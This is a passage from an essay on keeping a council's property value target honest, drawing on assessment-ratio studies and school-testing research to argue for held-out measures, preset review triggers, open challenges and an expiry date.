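Such errors are common in the United States. Christopher Berry's *Reassessing the Property Tax* (2021) used millions of home sales and found that the cheapest tenth of homes in a jurisdiction faced, on average, more than twice the effective tax rate of the most expensive tenth. Avenancio-León and Howard's *The Assessment Gap* (2022) found that Black and Hispanic homeowners paid 10 to 13 per cent more property tax than white homeowners for the same public services. A council that uses assessed values as its target would therefore tax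 neighbourhoods unfairly and also misjudge which ones had gained.

The price-related differential can also give a false alarm. Suppose an assessor correctly values two homes at $200,000 each. One owner sells in a hurry for $150,000, while the other finds an unusually keen buyer who pays $250,000. The ratios are 1.33 and 0.80, with a mean of 1.07, but the value-weighted ratio is 1. The differential is therefore 1.07, although the assessor made no mistake. Analysts can reduce this problem by ranking homes by the average of their sale price and assessed value, so that an unusually high or low sale price matters less. Random variation of this kind would have to be very large to produce a gap like Berry's.

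For a council with a property value target, changes in the ratio of assessed values to sale prices matter more than its level. If assessed values rise by 10 per cent while the prices of similar homes rise by 4 per cent, a ratio of 0.807 becomes 0.854. The assessor may have started setting values higher to help the council reach its target, or may have corrected old values that were too low. The dates of the last revaluation should help to show which happened.

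Assessors can manipulate the check as well, by changing the assessed value of each home that sells to match its price and leaving the others alone. The ratios then look almost perfect, but they don't show how accurately the unsold homes are valued. Assessors call this practice sales chasing. The council can detect it by comparing how much assessed values changed for sold and unsold homes on the same streets. A rise of 8 per cent for sold homes and 2 per cent for the rest would be suspicious.

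### A measure with no reward attached

These tests can show that a reported property value is wrong, but not that a correct one has stopped tracking residents' welfare. If a council raises prices by refusing building permits, every sale is genuine and every assessment may match the sale price. To detect this, the council needs a measure that is kept out of the target, such as how many tenants can afford to stay in the town.

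School tests provide the best evidence for this method. In 1996 Chicago began to use scores on one test to decide which pupils had to repeat a year and which schools to put on probation. Schools risked probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. Pupils also took a state test that had much lower stakes. Brian Jacob, in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), found that reading and maths scores on Chicago's test rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with other large Midwestern cities. Younger pupils made no comparable gain on the state test.

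Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggested that pupils had tried harder and learned skills specific to the test. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education and spent less time on science and social studies. The policy seemed to change classroom practice, but anyone relying on the rewarded scores alone would have overestimated how much pupils had learned.

In the early 1990s, Kentucky gave schools cash rewards for better results on a new state test. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron (1998) compared these results with those from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that only a sample of pupils take and that gives no school a score. Over two years, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but did not rise on the federal one. Maths scores rose on both, but roughly four times as much on the state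 test. If the tests covered the same skills, only about a quarter of the maths gain carried over to the federal test.

Some of the gain that didn't appear on the federal test may have been real, because the state test could have covered things the federal one left out. Pupils may also have tried less hard on the federal test, which didn't count. But if they were equally careless in both years, both federal scores would be lower and the change between them would be much the same.

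A council should likewise compare changes in the two measures, starting before it introduces the reward. Suppose property values were rising by 2 per cent a year while the share of tenants who could afford to stay remained at 70 per cent. After the council adopted the target, values rose by 5 per cent a year and that share fell to 60 per cent. The target may have caused the fall, but so might a new employer that attracted richer residents. Comparing the town with similar towns that have no such target would help to separate the two explanations.

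### Setting the trigger for a review

Before it sees any results, the council should decide what result would make it revise the target. Otherwise, officials who like the target can explain away every bad figure, and its opponents can use any dip as an argument against it.

For example, suppose a city surveys 400 tenants each year, and about half say that they can afford to stay. Because of chance differences in who answers, the change from one year to the next has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The city could set its trigger in several ways:

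| Tenants surveyed each year | Fall that triggers a review | Chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed | Chance of noticing a real fall of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3 points | 20% | 71% |
| 400 | 7 points | 2% | 29% |
| 1,600 | 3.5 points | 2% | 80% |

A stricter trigger prevents most false alarms but misses most real falls. Surveying four times as many tenants reduces both errors but costs more. Running more tests produces more false alarms. If a council runs four independent tests a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it will get at least one in about 19 per cent of years.

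False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when a test is fairly accurate. Suppose 10 of 200 towns manipulate their figures, and a test flags 80 per cent of the manipulators and 10 per cent of the honest towns. The test will flag eight manipulators and 19 honest towns. A flag should therefore lead to an investigation and not directly to a penalty.

Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt helped Chicago with such an investigation. They looked for classrooms where scores jumped and then fell back and where many pupils gave the same unlikely series of answers. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. When the school district retested some classes under supervision, scores fell sharply in the suspected classes. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers mostly kept their gains, so the retest also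 cleared good teachers whom a simple check for large gains would have flagged.

Property values can also look odd for innocent reasons. Fannie Mae's *Housing Market Effects of Appraising Below Contract* attributes some low appraisals to unusual homes, appraisers who lag behind a recovering market, and a shortage of similar sales. A council that punished assessors for every low figure would again push them towards the agreed price.

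### Who can challenge the figure, and when it expires

People are more likely to report an error that costs them money. The seller, the broker and the lender all have reason to object to an appraisal that is too low, because it can delay or cancel the sale. Fannie Mae estimates that a low appraisal raises the chance of this from 25 to 32 per cent. The buyer may benefit, because a low appraisal can lead to a lower price. Calem and colleagues cite a study in which the chance of the parties renegotiating a lower price rose from 8 to 51 per cent when the appraisal was low. But a buyer who never receives a low appraisal doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

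Owners already appeal against high assessments of their own homes, but when the target is a town's total property value, few people have a reason to check whether that total is too high. The council should let tenants, people seeking homes and neighbouring towns challenge it, and give them access to the data and method. Someone other than the manager whose bonus depends on the target should decide their challenges.

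The held-out measure needs protection as well. Once a fall in the tenant survey can end the bonus, managers have a reason to influence the survey, even though nobody is paid for a good result. The council could have another organisation run it, draw a new sample each year and change some of the questions, while keeping enough the same to compare results across years. AI engineers face a milder version when they repeatedly use the same held-out test to choose between training runs, because the best result will partly reflect luck.

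Replacing a corrupted measure may not help for long. Koretz and colleagues (1991) studied a school district that switched to a different test. Average third-grade maths scores fell by about half a school year, then recovered over the next few years. But when the researchers gave the old test again, pupils scored about half a year below those who had taken it when it counted. Much of the recovery was therefore specific to the new test.

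An expiry date forces the council to reconsider the target even if nobody complains, provided the council respects the date. The first window tax law set a three-year term, according to *The Window Tax* (Schwab and Oates, 2014), an earlier version of their article. Governments kept the tax until 1851, and tripled its rates in 1797, largely because they needed the money. A property value target could survive in the same way if managers' pay or a grant programme came to depend on it.

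The council could therefore make the target lapse after five years unless councillors vote to renew it, and require an independent report on the held-out measure before the vote. Five years may be too short to judge a new school, and a manager has less reason to start such a project if the bonus may end before prices respond. The council can reduce this problem by promising to honour bonuses already earned and by collecting the old figures for a few years after the target ends to see whether the gains last.
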